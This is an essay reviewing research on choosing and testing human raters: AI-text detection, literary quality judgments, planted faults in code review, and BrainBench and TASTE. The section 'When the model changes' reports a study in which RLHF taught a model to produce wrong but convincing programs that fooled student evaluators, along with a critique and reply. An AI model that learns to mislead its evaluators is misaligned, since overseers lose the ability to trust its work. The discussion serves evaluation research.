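Chakrabarty and colleagues then repeated the comparison with fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training data. Each copy wrote one new passage, which readers compared with the three human imitations of that author.

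This time a majority of the trained readers favoured AI in 62% of the 90 pairs, and a majority of the lay readers did so in 69%. The table shows individual readers' choices about writing quality. The agreement columns are calculated from the published κ values.

| Readers | AI passages | Chose AI | κ | Two readers agreed | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 27% | 0.41 | 77% | 61% |
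| Lay | Prompted | 57% | 0.08 | 55% | 51% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 | 84% | 51% |
| Lay | Fine-tuned | 70% | 0.12 | 63% | 58% |

The trained readers clearly changed their verdict, but it is less certain that they would prefer fine-tuned AI to human writing in general. The 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages, each used three times. If the result depended mainly on the quality of those 30, the true rate at which trained readers prefer AI could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that AI won on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count pools both groups. Each pair had 21 lay readers and only three trained ones, so the count mostly reflects lay opinion.

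The comparison wasn't quite even, either. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages, and they regenerated any passage that left out part of the content. The human writers had no such help, and they had seen 20 passages by the author rather than whole books. One writer admitted in an interview that they saw the task partly as paid work and had limited time for it. The human passages may therefore not have been these writers' best work, and a reader who preferred the AI version may have been right.

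### Stylistic tics or good judgment

Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the trained readers used stylistic tics, such as clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language, to tell AI text from human text. Fine-tuning removed these tics. On this account, the readers' 82.7% largely reflected their ability to recognise a chatbot's habits, and an employer would learn little from it about how they judge writing without those habits.

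But they may also have judged quality correctly both times. If the prompted passages were worse than the human ones and the fine-tuned passages were better, a good judge should prefer the human passage in the first comparison and the AI passage in the second. The two explanations overlap because a cliché is both a fault and a sign of AI. A reader who marks a passage down for its clichés is judging quality, even if they can't spot any other fault.

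The trained readers' agreement rose from a κ of 0.41 to 0.67 when they judged the fine-tuned passages. If they had relied only on tics, it should have fallen towards chance, so they were evidently responding to something else they could all see. Their explanations support this. Two readers who compared imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux independently criticised one passage for explaining too much, and both praised the other for a line in which the narrator admits that she didn't know what yogurt was.

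They may have shared a school's taste rather than an eye for quality. One writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's sameness was no different from the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs," and another said that MFA students arrive having read the same books. People with the same training can agree closely about a passage that readers from another tradition would find mannered.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the tics directly. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage that Pangram scored as AI, while lay readers' choices were barely related to the score. The researchers estimate that clichés account for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices, and that the three features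 they measured, including clichés, together account for about a quarter. The rest could be due to subtler tics or real weaknesses in the writing.

After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of the link between Pangram's scores and readers' choices, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning had reduced the artificial style. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the 30 passages as AI-written, which is one passage, so its scores varied very little and there was little for clichés to explain.

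Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared each reader group's verdicts on quality and style. Among trained readers, the correlation between the two fell from 0.64 for prompted passages to 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. They think the AI style had influenced how readers judged everything else, and that without it readers could assess quality separately. However, the correlation would also be high if the prompted models were bad at both.

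Adding harmless signs of AI to human passages, such as a character's name that chatbots overuse, would be more useful than editing the clichés out of the prompted passages. Readers who judge quality should ignore the name, while readers who are hunting for AI should start choosing the other passage. Removing the clichés wouldn't separate the two explanations, because under both, readers would like the edited passages more.

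Every pair in the experiment matched a human passage with an AI one, but the researchers could also leave AI out altogether. They could take a published story, make the narrator contradict herself in one copy, and ask which copy is better. Trained readers who reliably chose the undamaged copy would show at least one skill that doesn't depend on spotting AI writing by its tics. I expect most of the trained readers would pass, because their explanations were so specific, but we can't confirm this from the existing data.

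### Recognising AI text

Some people can spot AI text extremely well, though early research suggested otherwise. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowd workers each read five short stories, news articles or recipes and said whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was its successor, GPT-3. They gave contradictory reasons, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

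Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on new groups of workers. One group read advice on what to look for, another practised on three single texts with the answers explained, and a third practised on pairs of human and machine texts. Practice on single texts worked best, but it raised accuracy only to about 55%, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Three examples are very few for learning a new skill, and five test texts per person were too few to identify anyone with unusual ability. Still, an average so close to 50% makes a large minority of experts unlikely.

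In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result with newer models and a few carefully chosen people. They took 150 articles from American publications such as National Geographic and the Wall Street Journal, and had AI models write 150 more from the same titles and subtitles. Five frequent users of language models labelled all 300 articles one at a time, and their majority vote was wrong about one article.

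Four other people, who didn't use language models for writing, labelled the first 60 articles. They called 57% of the AI articles AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. On the same articles, the five frequent users called an average of 93% of the AI articles AI and about 3% of the human ones, for a d′ above 3. The non-users rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the frequent users at 4.4, so an employer would have had trouble telling the two groups apart by confidence.

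The five were frequent users of language models, and the researchers had also selected them with a blind test. One came from a pilot study. To find the other four, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people who regularly used language models and had edited AI text, and gave them five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where the pass mark was 54. Four of them passed.

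The study's procedure closely resembles the two-stage test recommended earlier. A guesser has a 19% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. The first 60 articles helped to select the people whose accuracy the study reports, so accuracy is more fairly measured on the other 240, which they hadn't seen before. The single mistake was among those, which makes the error rate 1 in 240.

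Six of the ten recruits failed despite having the right experience. The first five articles were unusually hard, so some of the six might have done well on ordinary ones. Still, Russell and colleagues' evidence supports hiring people who have passed a test more strongly than it supports hiring anyone who uses ChatGPT every day.

### The cues they used

Russell and colleagues asked the five annotators to explain each label in a paragraph. The annotators mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, for example a habit of listing exactly three things. Grammar, originality and the quality of quotations each came up in about a quarter. The experts quoted in AI-written articles tended to sound like each other and like the article itself.

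Inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. Experienced readers knew which words to look for, while inexperienced readers treated any unusual word as a sign of AI. They also expected AI writing to contain more mistakes than human writing, but it contained fewer.

Each of the five favoured different cues. One noticed names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude did include someone called Emily or Sarah. Another focused on whether the quotations sounded natural. They therefore tended to make different mistakes, which is why their majority vote did better than most of them did individually.

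Individual cues stopped working when the AI changed. One reader identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. Russell and colleagues then switched to o1-pro, a newer model that used more contractions and slang. This reader took informality as a sign of human writing and caught only 17%. In the last round, the researchers gave the model a list of the readers' cues and told it to avoid them. The same reader caught none of the 30 AI articles, while the other four still caught at least 87%.

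The models that experts faced in these tests kept much of their usual style. Fine-tuning on one author's books seems to remove more of that style. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New Yorker report in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell such imitations from human writing. GPT-3 may have been hard to spot in 2021 for a similar reason, since Clark and colleagues had it continue from human examples rather than answer as a chatbot. If so, readers' ability to recognise AI text depends heavily on the kind of AI text in the test.

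### Whether spotting AI predicts judging quality

Origin is easier to check than quality, so a detection test would be a convenient way to choose raters if people who can spot AI text were also good judges of writing. Russell and colleagues never asked their readers which article was better, so their study can't show whether this is true. The cues readers used to spot AI text suggest that the two skills overlap only partly. Stale phrasing and quotations that all sound alike are real faults, so noticing them helps a rater judge quality. Naming a character Emily is also a cue, but it doesn't make the writing worse. Correct grammar is a virtue, and a rater who marked it down in preference data because it seemed like a sign of AI would teach a model to make mistakes.

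The reader who missed all 30 articles was a professional copyeditor and proofreader. Someone with that score may still be able to improve a paragraph. In the paintings test, the people who disliked AI art were the best at detecting it, yet nearly half of them chose an AI picture as their favourite.

The fine-tuned passages also suggest that readers can agree on a text's quality without knowing where it came from. Pangram missed nearly all of these passages, and several of the trained readers were shocked to learn what they had chosen, yet the group agreed about quality more than before. A detection test would therefore have missed whatever they were using to judge quality, though their shared judgment may still be wrong.

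A researcher could measure the connection between detecting AI writing and judging quality by giving the same people a separate test of each, using human writing with planted faults for the quality test. Five people would be far too few, since detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 people and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Until someone shows this link for the kind of writing a company needs rated, the company should treat a detection score as evidence only of a person's ability to detect AI writing.

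### Different tastes or different abilities

Trained and lay readers may just want different things, though this section has so far treated the trained readers as potentially better judges. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that much of the disagreement over AI fiction comes from differences in what readers value. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. They then trained a small model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and examined which features it relied on.

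The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood. Literature students were in both groups.

Marco and colleagues start from the idea that readers add up a story's features, each multiplied by a personal weight. Two careful readers can therefore read the same stories accurately and still disagree about which is better. For example, if one story scores 8 for clarity and 4 for originality, and another scores 5 and 8, a reader who weights clarity at 70% and originality at 30% values the stories at 6.8 and 5.9 and picks the first. A reader with the reverse weights values them at 5.2 and 7.1 and picks the second.

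The explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected show this kind of difference. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more, quoted more lines, and discussed the narrator's voice and how an image served the theme. One lay reader complained about an imitation of David Foster Wallace: "Why are the sentences so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for his long sentences, so this reader had noticed the main feature of his style but disliked it.

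Marco and colleagues' data can't show how much of the gap between lay and expert readers comes from taste, because the two groups mostly judged different stories. Lay readers preferred AI 58% of the time in a set of film synopses by a small AI model and average human writers. Experts preferred AI 2% of the time in a set where the human stories came from *The New Yorker*. Lay readers might also have rejected AI if the human stories they read had been that good. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and their definition of an expert is approximate. Their method also treats every set of weights as equally valid, so it would classify an incompetent reader as someone with an unusual preference.

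Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because both groups read the same pairs. Their question about style is especially useful because readers saw the author's real passage and had to say which imitation was closer to it, so whether they liked long sentences shouldn't have mattered.

Trained readers chose the AI imitation as closer about 29% of the time with prompting alone and 74% after fine-tuning, while lay readers went from 51% to 80%. Both groups noticed the improvement, but the lay readers' choices changed less. Lay readers also agreed with each other less about style, with a κ of 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 for trained readers. Taste alone doesn't easily explain this, and the lay readers were probably less sensitive to style or paid less attention to it. Trained readers earned $100 for ten comparisons and lay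 readers about $15 an hour, so some of the gap may come from effort rather than ability.

A developer may have good reasons to follow lay readers' preferences, but should still find out whether those readers noticed the differences between the passages they compared. An examiner could put a contradiction in one of two passages, let readers choose, and then ask whether they saw anything wrong. Preferring the flawed passage for its warmth is a matter of taste if the reader saw the contradiction, but a reader who missed it might have chosen differently after a closer look.

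## Code review with planted faults

A programmer who changes a shared program usually has to show the change to a colleague before it goes in. The colleague reads it, comments on anything that looks wrong, and approves it or sends it back. Researchers can turn this routine, called code review, into a blind test by planting a fault in the change and checking whether the reviewer reports it.

Code suits this kind of test because the examiner can often prove that a fault is real by running the program. Someone who alters a novel or a scientific abstract has to trust that the original was better. If a function is supposed to charge employees for extra vacation days, the examiner can enter minus five days and see whether it pays them instead. Running the program doesn't reveal every fault, since one that protects passwords with an outdated method will work normally until someone steals them.

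The reviewer also has to say what is wrong, which leaves little room for luck. Someone guessing between two essays is right half the time, but someone who comments on ten random lines of a 145-line change will hit a particular faulty line only about 7% of the time, and would still have to explain the fault. Surface cues also matter less, because there is no second version whose length or layout could reveal the answer. However, the examiner has to read every comment and decide whether it counts as finding the fault.

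### A missing check in a vacation program

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, more than half of them working software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers didn't mention security. Each participant saw one of two versions, and both failed to check what users typed in.

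In one version, the program built a database query by pasting in whatever it received as the employee number. An attacker could enter a fragment of query instead and make the query match every employee. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook vulnerability. In the other version, the program multiplied the number of vacation days by a price without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money.

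After the review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the other flaw, but that figure compares odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). The share of reviewers who found the SQL injection was about three times as high, which is still a big difference between two flaws with the same cause and much the same remedy. Those who found it mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had dealt with it before. A test of well-known faults therefore partly measures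 whether someone has already seen them. This is useful to know about an applicant, but many of the mistakes in AI answers aren't well known.

Every participant's code also contained an ordinary bug that made the program handle a rare case wrongly. Seventy-six of the 146 participants found it, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to find the security flaw. This is weak evidence against a general skill at reviewing code. But one fault of each kind is a very crude measure of a person's ability, so the experiment could only have detected a close link between the two skills.

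### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the flaw found it. Nobody reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw just by rereading. Nobody found the ordinary bug the second time, which suggests that rereading alone did little, but the warning had also pointed reviewers away from ordinary bugs.

A later experiment avoids this problem. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave different instructions to randomly chosen groups. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws: it copied the user's private details into a log file when something went wrong, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

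One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security. The other two groups were told the same thing and also received a checklist, which had 22 items for one group and seven, chosen to fit this code, for the other. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
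|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus the 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus the seven-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Of the people told to look for security problems, with or without a checklist, 72% found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of those given no instruction. Because Braz and colleagues assigned people at random, the instruction almost certainly caused most of this difference.

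The checklists made no significant difference. With groups this small, the shorter checklist's true effect on finding the MD5 flaw could be anything from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of 28, so we can't conclude that checklists are useless. Participants' explanations suggest that the benefit might be small because people who are reminded to check the algorithm still have to know which algorithms are safe. Most of those who had a checklist and still missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge, and one had considered the algorithm and decided it was a good choice.

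The researchers scored only whether people found the planted flaws. In signal detection terms, the instruction may have lowered reviewers' threshold for reporting a flaw as well as directing their attention, so they may also have raised more false alarms, which the scoring didn't count. A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because recognising MD5 as unsafe takes knowledge.

### Attention and ability

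A company that tests raters has to decide whether a low score means that they didn't look for that kind of fault or that they couldn't recognise it. Suppose that a reviewer must do both to find a fault. The chance of finding it is then the chance of looking multiplied by the chance of recognising it. If everyone who was told to look for security problems did so, 46% could recognise the log flaw. Only 3% of the uninstructed group found it, which implies that about 7% of them were looking (0.07 × 46% ≈ 3%). The same calculation for MD5 implies that 35% were looking.

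These figures are rough, and the 3% is a single person. But it makes sense that reviewers without instructions caught the MD5 fault more often than the logging one. Anyone who knows about MD5 can spot the problem from its name in the code, whereas a log message looks harmless unless the reader is already thinking about what it might reveal.

Instructions can therefore change which of two applicants looks better. Suppose Finn recognises 80% of security flaws but looks for them only 20% of the time unless asked, while Gita recognises 50% and always looks. Finn finds 16% of the flaws without instructions and 80% with them, while Gita finds 50% either way. A company that tested them without instructions would reject Finn, even though he would be the better reviewer if one sentence in his guidelines told him to look for security flaws.

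The simplest approach would be to test people with the instructions they will have on the job. If the guidelines tell raters to check for security problems, the test should too. But no guidelines can list every way an answer might be wrong, and Gita's habit of looking for faults is worth more than Finn's knowledge when a fault isn't listed.

The vacation experiment suggests a way to measure both. Applicants first review the work under normal instructions, and those who miss the fault look again after a warning. Someone who finds it only after the warning probably needs better instructions, and someone who still misses it probably lacks the knowledge. Of the 28 people who missed the SQL injection, 13 found it after the warning and 15 did not. Of the 52 who missed the unchecked quantity, only 7 found it after the warning, so better instructions would have helped much less.

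Asking applicants what they look for is a poor substitute for testing them with planted faults. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners. When asked which issues they focus on in reviews, nine mentioned security. After security had come up in the survey, 111 said they always consider it.

### Experience, false alarms and panels

Years of professional experience didn't significantly predict who found the flaws in either experiment. Reviewing code more often predicted better results in the vacation experiment but not in the registration one. A habit of thinking about security while writing code predicted success in both, though in the registration experiment only for the log flaw. Participants reported this habit themselves, and in the registration experiment they did so just after learning which flaws they had missed, which may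 have affected their answers.

The researchers estimated the effects of about 20 characteristics at once from around 150 people, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

An older experiment comes closer to a test of individuals, because each person had more than one or two faults to find. The researchers hired 30 developers to check the same small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws of three types, and no developer found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more imaginary ones, which is what we'd expect if some people had a lower threshold for reporting a flaw.

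Reviewers are hard to rank when they can make any number of complaints. Suppose the code contains seven planted flaws. One reviewer makes four complaints, of which three are correct, and another makes 20, of which five are correct. The first misses four flaws and raises one false alarm, while the second misses two and raises 15. The second is the better choice only if a missed flaw does more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. The usual measure of skill, d′, can't be calculated here because it requires a false-alarm rate, and nobody can say how many places in the code could have attracted a false alarm. An examiner could get a rate by dividing the code into sections and asking reviewers whether each one contains a flaw.

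Seven faults are also too few to measure one person. If a reviewer finds three of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 10% to 82%. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues tried review tasks as a research method in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* because programming tasks take so much time and effort that studies often end up small. Reviewing may take less time and effort, but a test with enough faults to rank individuals would still be long.

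Experience looks worse in records of real work. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to have missed the defect. This may be because experienced reviewers get the hardest changes, or so many changes that they have to hurry. Paul and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the changes, such as how many directories they affected, but they couldn't fully adjust for how hard a defect was to see.

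They also found that reviewers were better at catching defects visible in a few lines than defects that required understanding much more of the program. A fault planted in a 150-line extract is usually the easier kind. A reviewer could do well on such a test and still miss a fault in how two distant parts of a program interact, just as a rater might spot a wrong date but not notice that an answer's conclusion contradicts its opening.

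Even good reviewers miss a lot, and how much it helps to use several depends on how the company combines their verdicts. Suppose five people review the same code, and each independently has a 21% chance of noticing the fault, as with the unchecked quantity. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%, but the chance that a majority notices is only about 7%. A majority vote will therefore usually miss the error, and so will Nvidia's rule of discarding outlying marks. Asking raters to name any fault they find, rather than just give a mark such as +2, gives the others something specific to check.

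### Code written by AI

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes.

Experiments have found smaller and less consistent effects. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The distances their eyes jumped, which indicate how closely someone is reading, hardly changed. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, so it's unknown whether the extra time helped.

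In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 developers code from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot to check and repair, and told half of them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, knowing the source increased some kinds of checking and improved performance in some respects. They also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

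Labelling code as AI-written may have little effect because reviewers still don't know what to look for. By contrast, "We are interested in security" directs them to passwords, logs and user input.

Reviewers can judge the same code differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labelled the code as the work of a junior or a very senior engineer, who either had or had not used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings of these engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code themselves. But they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the supposed author was junior. A test of raters should therefore hide the author's status as well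 as the answer.

The researchers can't be sure how many people noticed the AI label, which was part of a short message next to the code. Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the researchers began requiring at least one. When an engineer says nothing, the examiner can't tell whether they missed the bug or didn't bother to report it.

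### When the model changes

Researchers or ordinary programmers made all the faults described so far. Raters of AI systems face a harder problem if training teaches a system to produce faults that raters miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after training. For the programming part, they recruited ten students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each program solved a set problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written each program. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the roughly 34 tests that came with its problem.

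The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train the model, so they used a substitute reward. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), so the reward imitated their judgments fairly well.

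After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Both rates rose even though the students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

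The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named functions. In one example, the students could easily find the original model's error because it was inside a short function. The trained model's program for the same problem had no such function and passed fewer of the official tests (27% against 58%), but it passed all of the evaluator's tests. This fits the experiment with 385 developers, where complexity made people accept more mistakes.

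The researchers also tested question answering, where 35 people had three minutes to judge answers about a long passage. With a reward model trained for this task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. With a general reward model trained on public preference data, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

Another group of researchers later examined the published code and argued that the training was too unusual to support such a broad conclusion. In the question-answering task, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of its typical length, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward models weren't given the passage, and could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The original paper mentions neither fact. When the critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step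 reasoning, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward.

The original team replied that companies with limited computing power also cut long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent supervisors who have no time to read it. They accepted that people could disagree about which deception counts as intended, but stood by their claim.

The critics seem right that we can't use a model trained without the passage to measure how often ordinary training misleads people, but their own rerun leaves some questions open. When they restored the cuts, accuracy fell, but the original problem, in which reward rises while accuracy drops, did not return, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must explain part of the change. They also didn't repeat the tests with human judges. For programming, they found that the software had cut off about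 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws accounted for most of the result.

The same ten students, with the same time limit, were much worse at judging one model's programs than another's, which matters more for choosing raters than the dispute over why the trained model wrote misleading programs. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs. A rater's error rate therefore depends on which model's work they are judging, and a score from a test built on an old model's mistakes may overstate how well the rater will judge a new model. Both models were small and far weaker than today's, so these exact percentages are unlikely to hold now.

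An examiner can limit the problem by taking new test items from the current model and running the programs to confirm the faults. This is hard to do often because each test would take a rater about 30 hours. Telling a rater who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time takes roughly 200 judgments, at about nine minutes per program. Wen and colleagues didn't compare stronger and weaker evaluators, so we don't know whether better raters would have resisted the trained model or just taken longer to be fooled.

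## Scientific abstracts, research proposals and legal documents

An examiner can confirm that a program has a bug by running it, but research proposals and legal memos can't be checked this way, so a test of professional judgment needs another source for its answer key. Researchers have recently tried three: the results of real experiments, the opinions of other experts, and the quality level at which they had told an AI model to write. All three tests produce a percentage, but a low score means something different in each.

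### Published results as the key

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from scientific abstracts. For each of 200 abstracts published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but different results, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The altered abstract had to be false but still make sense, so the neuroscientist also had to change any later sentence that gave the answer away.

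GPT-4 made another 100 pairs. Its instructions warn that an altered abstract may also be true. For example, if a study found activity in one brain region and the altered abstract names a different one, the second region may also have been active but not reported.

The researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists and dropped 31, mostly for failing simple attention checks, never rating their confidence or admitting that they had cheated. The other 171 ranged from students to faculty and averaged ten years' experience. They picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, for a d′ of about 0.5. Someone who knew the answer to 27% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would do equally well.

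Participants also rated their own expertise on each abstract's topic. Accuracy was 66.2% when these ratings were in the top fifth, but that figure comes from only about 200 judgments, so the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

Confidence predicted accuracy better. Luo and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 1 to 100 for each pair and fitted a curve to the results. The published figures are heavily rounded, but they imply accuracy of about 51% for the least confident answers and somewhere between 63% and 82% for the most confident. This is a good reason to ask raters how sure they are of each choice, but not to hire confident people, because the curve pools everyone's answers and doesn't show whether people who were more confident overall were also more accurate.

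### How the language models chose

Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% on the same 200 pairs. They dated from 2022 and 2023, and today's models are far stronger. Nobody asked them which abstract was real. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the researchers used those probabilities to calculate each abstract's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the model:

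perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4.

The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, however small the difference. Suppose two versions of a 200-word abstract differ in a single word, and the model gives "increases" a probability of 60% and "decreases" 30%. If all the other probabilities are the same, the perplexities differ by only 0.35%, but the model still gets credit for choosing "increases".

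The models' 81% accuracy shows that they had learned a great deal about what neuroscientists tend to find, but not that they could judge the quality of research, because both versions of each abstract described the same study with the same methods. Luo and colleagues ruled out some simple shortcuts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. Several checks found no sign that they had memorised the abstracts.

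But the test can require quite modest skill. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), entirely on neuroscience publications. It matched the human experts' score of 63%, though it would not be competent to review a grant application. A version six times larger scored 72%.

A rater who relies on what is typical will also be wrong about true results that overturn expectations, which may be the most important ones. To test scientific judgment, an examiner could do the reverse of BrainBench by keeping the results and damaging the method, for instance by removing the control group, and then ask which study is more convincing.

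### What the neuroscientists' score means

The models' higher score shows that the abstracts contained clues that most of the experts missed or didn't know how to use. Without that score, the neuroscientists' 63% could have meant that the task was close to impossible, because experiments are partly unpredictable. The wine competitions never had evidence like this, so nobody could say whether the judges were poor or the wines too similar.

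The models and the experts also struggled with different abstracts. The correlation between how hard pairs were for a model and for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. The true correlation with people is probably higher, because only about five experts judged each abstract, so their average is noisy. Still, a person and a model that make different mistakes can correct each other.

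The test gives very little information about any individual neuroscientist, because each one judged only nine pairs. Someone guessing would get at least seven right 9% of the time, and an expert of average accuracy would do so 30% of the time. An employer who set the pass mark at seven would therefore turn away most of the experts.

Experiments can also give the wrong answer, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a single study may fail to replicate. If one in ten published results were wrong, a scientist who was right about the brain 80% of the time would score only 74%. This problem is tolerable because it lowers everyone's score without favouring people who share a particular opinion.

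### Other researchers as the key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It may take years to find out whether a proposal was worth pursuing, and most will never be tried, so the answer key came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read each set of three and scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's). They also rated their confidence in the whole set as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for reading and scoring, and four for discussion.

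Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between people who had not discussed the proposals with each other. This was sensible, because someone whose partner has just persuaded them will agree with that partner even if the argument was unsound. The table leaves out ties.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
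| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 85 |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The rise from 53% to 68% reflects both discussion and the confidence filter, and discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Among medium-confidence preferences, agreement fell from 49% to 42%. Discussion may have helped mainly by making the researchers' confidence more reliable. Researchers who found that they had misread a proposal could lower their confidence, and those who were still confident afterwards had better reason to be.

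Baig and colleagues checked whether averaging the two partners' original scores would work as well as discussion. Averaging gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% after discussion, and they conclude that the conversation added something. They may be right, but the 57% comes from 44 comparisons and the 68% from 58, so the 11-point gap could easily be chance. All seven researchers who felt strongly about any preference after discussion agreed with others more often on those preferences than on their original ones, but for four of them this is based on four comparisons or fewer.

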